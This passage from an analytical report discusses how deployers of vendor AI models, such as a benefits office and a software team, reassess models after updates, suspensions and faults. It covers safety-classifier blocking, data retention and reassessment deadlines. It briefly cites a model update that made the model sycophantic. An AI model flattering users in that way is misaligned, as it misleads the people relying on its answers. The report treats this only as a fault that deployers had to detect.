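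The firm warns against simply switching to a vendor in another country, because that would replace one government's controls with another's. It suggests foreign models as backups, along with models that a company runs itself, as Britain's DWP does for its letter scanner. A deployer that runs its own model, however, has to maintain it and find its own fixes.

### Reassessing a model when it comes back

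Fable 5 returned under the same name but with a new safety classifier, an automated filter that controls which requests the model answers. Anthropic said the new filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

A software team that had tested Fable 5 before the suspension could not assume that its results still held. It would need to check how many of its normal requests the filter now blocked and how well Opus 4.8 handled those. Suppose Fable 5 solves 90% of the team's tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 80%. If the filter blocks 10% of requests at random, the overall success rate falls only from 90% to 89%. But if the blocked requests are all security fixes, the success rate for those fixes falls by ten points.

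The benefits office would have less to worry about, because sorting letters isn't a coding task. Rerunning the 2,000 old claims and counting any blocked requests would probably be enough to decide whether to do more. The announcement came on 30 June and access returned the next day, so the office could not have run even this short test before the model was available again. With 1,800 claims waiting, an office in a hurry would be tempted to skip the test, but it could instead keep the fallback running for one more day.

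With Fable 5, Anthropic also began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. No test of the model's answers would reveal this change. Benefit claims contain medical and financial details, and an office that had promised claimants a shorter retention period couldn't have switched to Fable 5 without breaking that promise. GitLab's procedure is useful for this kind of change because it makes a lawyer's review part of the decision to use a model. The legal review can run alongside the technical tests, so it need not lengthen the reassessment.

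### Whether a shorter interval would have helped

A shorter deadline would probably not have made much difference in any of these incidents. If a company had somehow learned of the GPT-4o update on 24 April and allowed itself 10 working days to reassess, its deadline would have been 8 May, nine days after OpenAI finished restoring the old version. Even a limit of two working days would have expired on Monday 28 April, when the rollback was already under way. The company could have avoided the fault only by keeping staff off the new version until it had passed a test for sycophancy, which few deployers would have thought to include.

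Deployers affected by the Anthropic faults had no announced change from which to count a reassessment deadline. During the Fable suspension, deployers had nothing to reassess until the model came back. Better monitoring and a tested fallback would have helped more than a tighter reassessment schedule.

However, these incidents became public because they affected many people at once, and the vendors had reason to investigate them. A reassessment deadline is most useful for a different kind of fault, such as a new version that misreads one benefits office's handwritten forms. The vendor may never hear about such a fault, and so never write a post-mortem, and the office may not publish it either. The public incidents therefore probably make deadlines look less useful than they are.

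The vendors' accounts also don't show how many bad decisions followed at the organisations using the models. OpenAI could say when it restored the earlier version, and Anthropic could measure the share of misrouted requests, but deployers would have to count the bad decisions themselves. Harm that a deployer prevents is even harder to see. If an office tests an update, finds a fault and avoids harm by staying on its old version for another month, outsiders see no incident.

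To measure the effect of a shorter interval, researchers would need to follow similar deployers through the same updates. They could compare, for example, offices that reassess within 10 days with offices that take 45, and count the harmful errors in each group before the reassessment ends. Each office would have to record when it learned of the update, when it switched, whether it continued, restricted or suspended use in the meantime, when it finished testing and what it found. Most of these facts should already be in its files.

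Sharing such records would help the offices well before anyone completed a study. When the benefits office had seen one bad update out of five, the true rate could have been from about 0.5% to 72%. If ten similar offices each contributed five updates and 10 of the 50 were bad, the range would narrow to roughly 10% to 34%. It should be somewhat wider in practice, because several offices would have tested the same updates. Most of the 10% to 34% range is above 12.5%, where restricting use became cheaper than continuing in the earlier example, and all of it is below 40%, where suspending use did.
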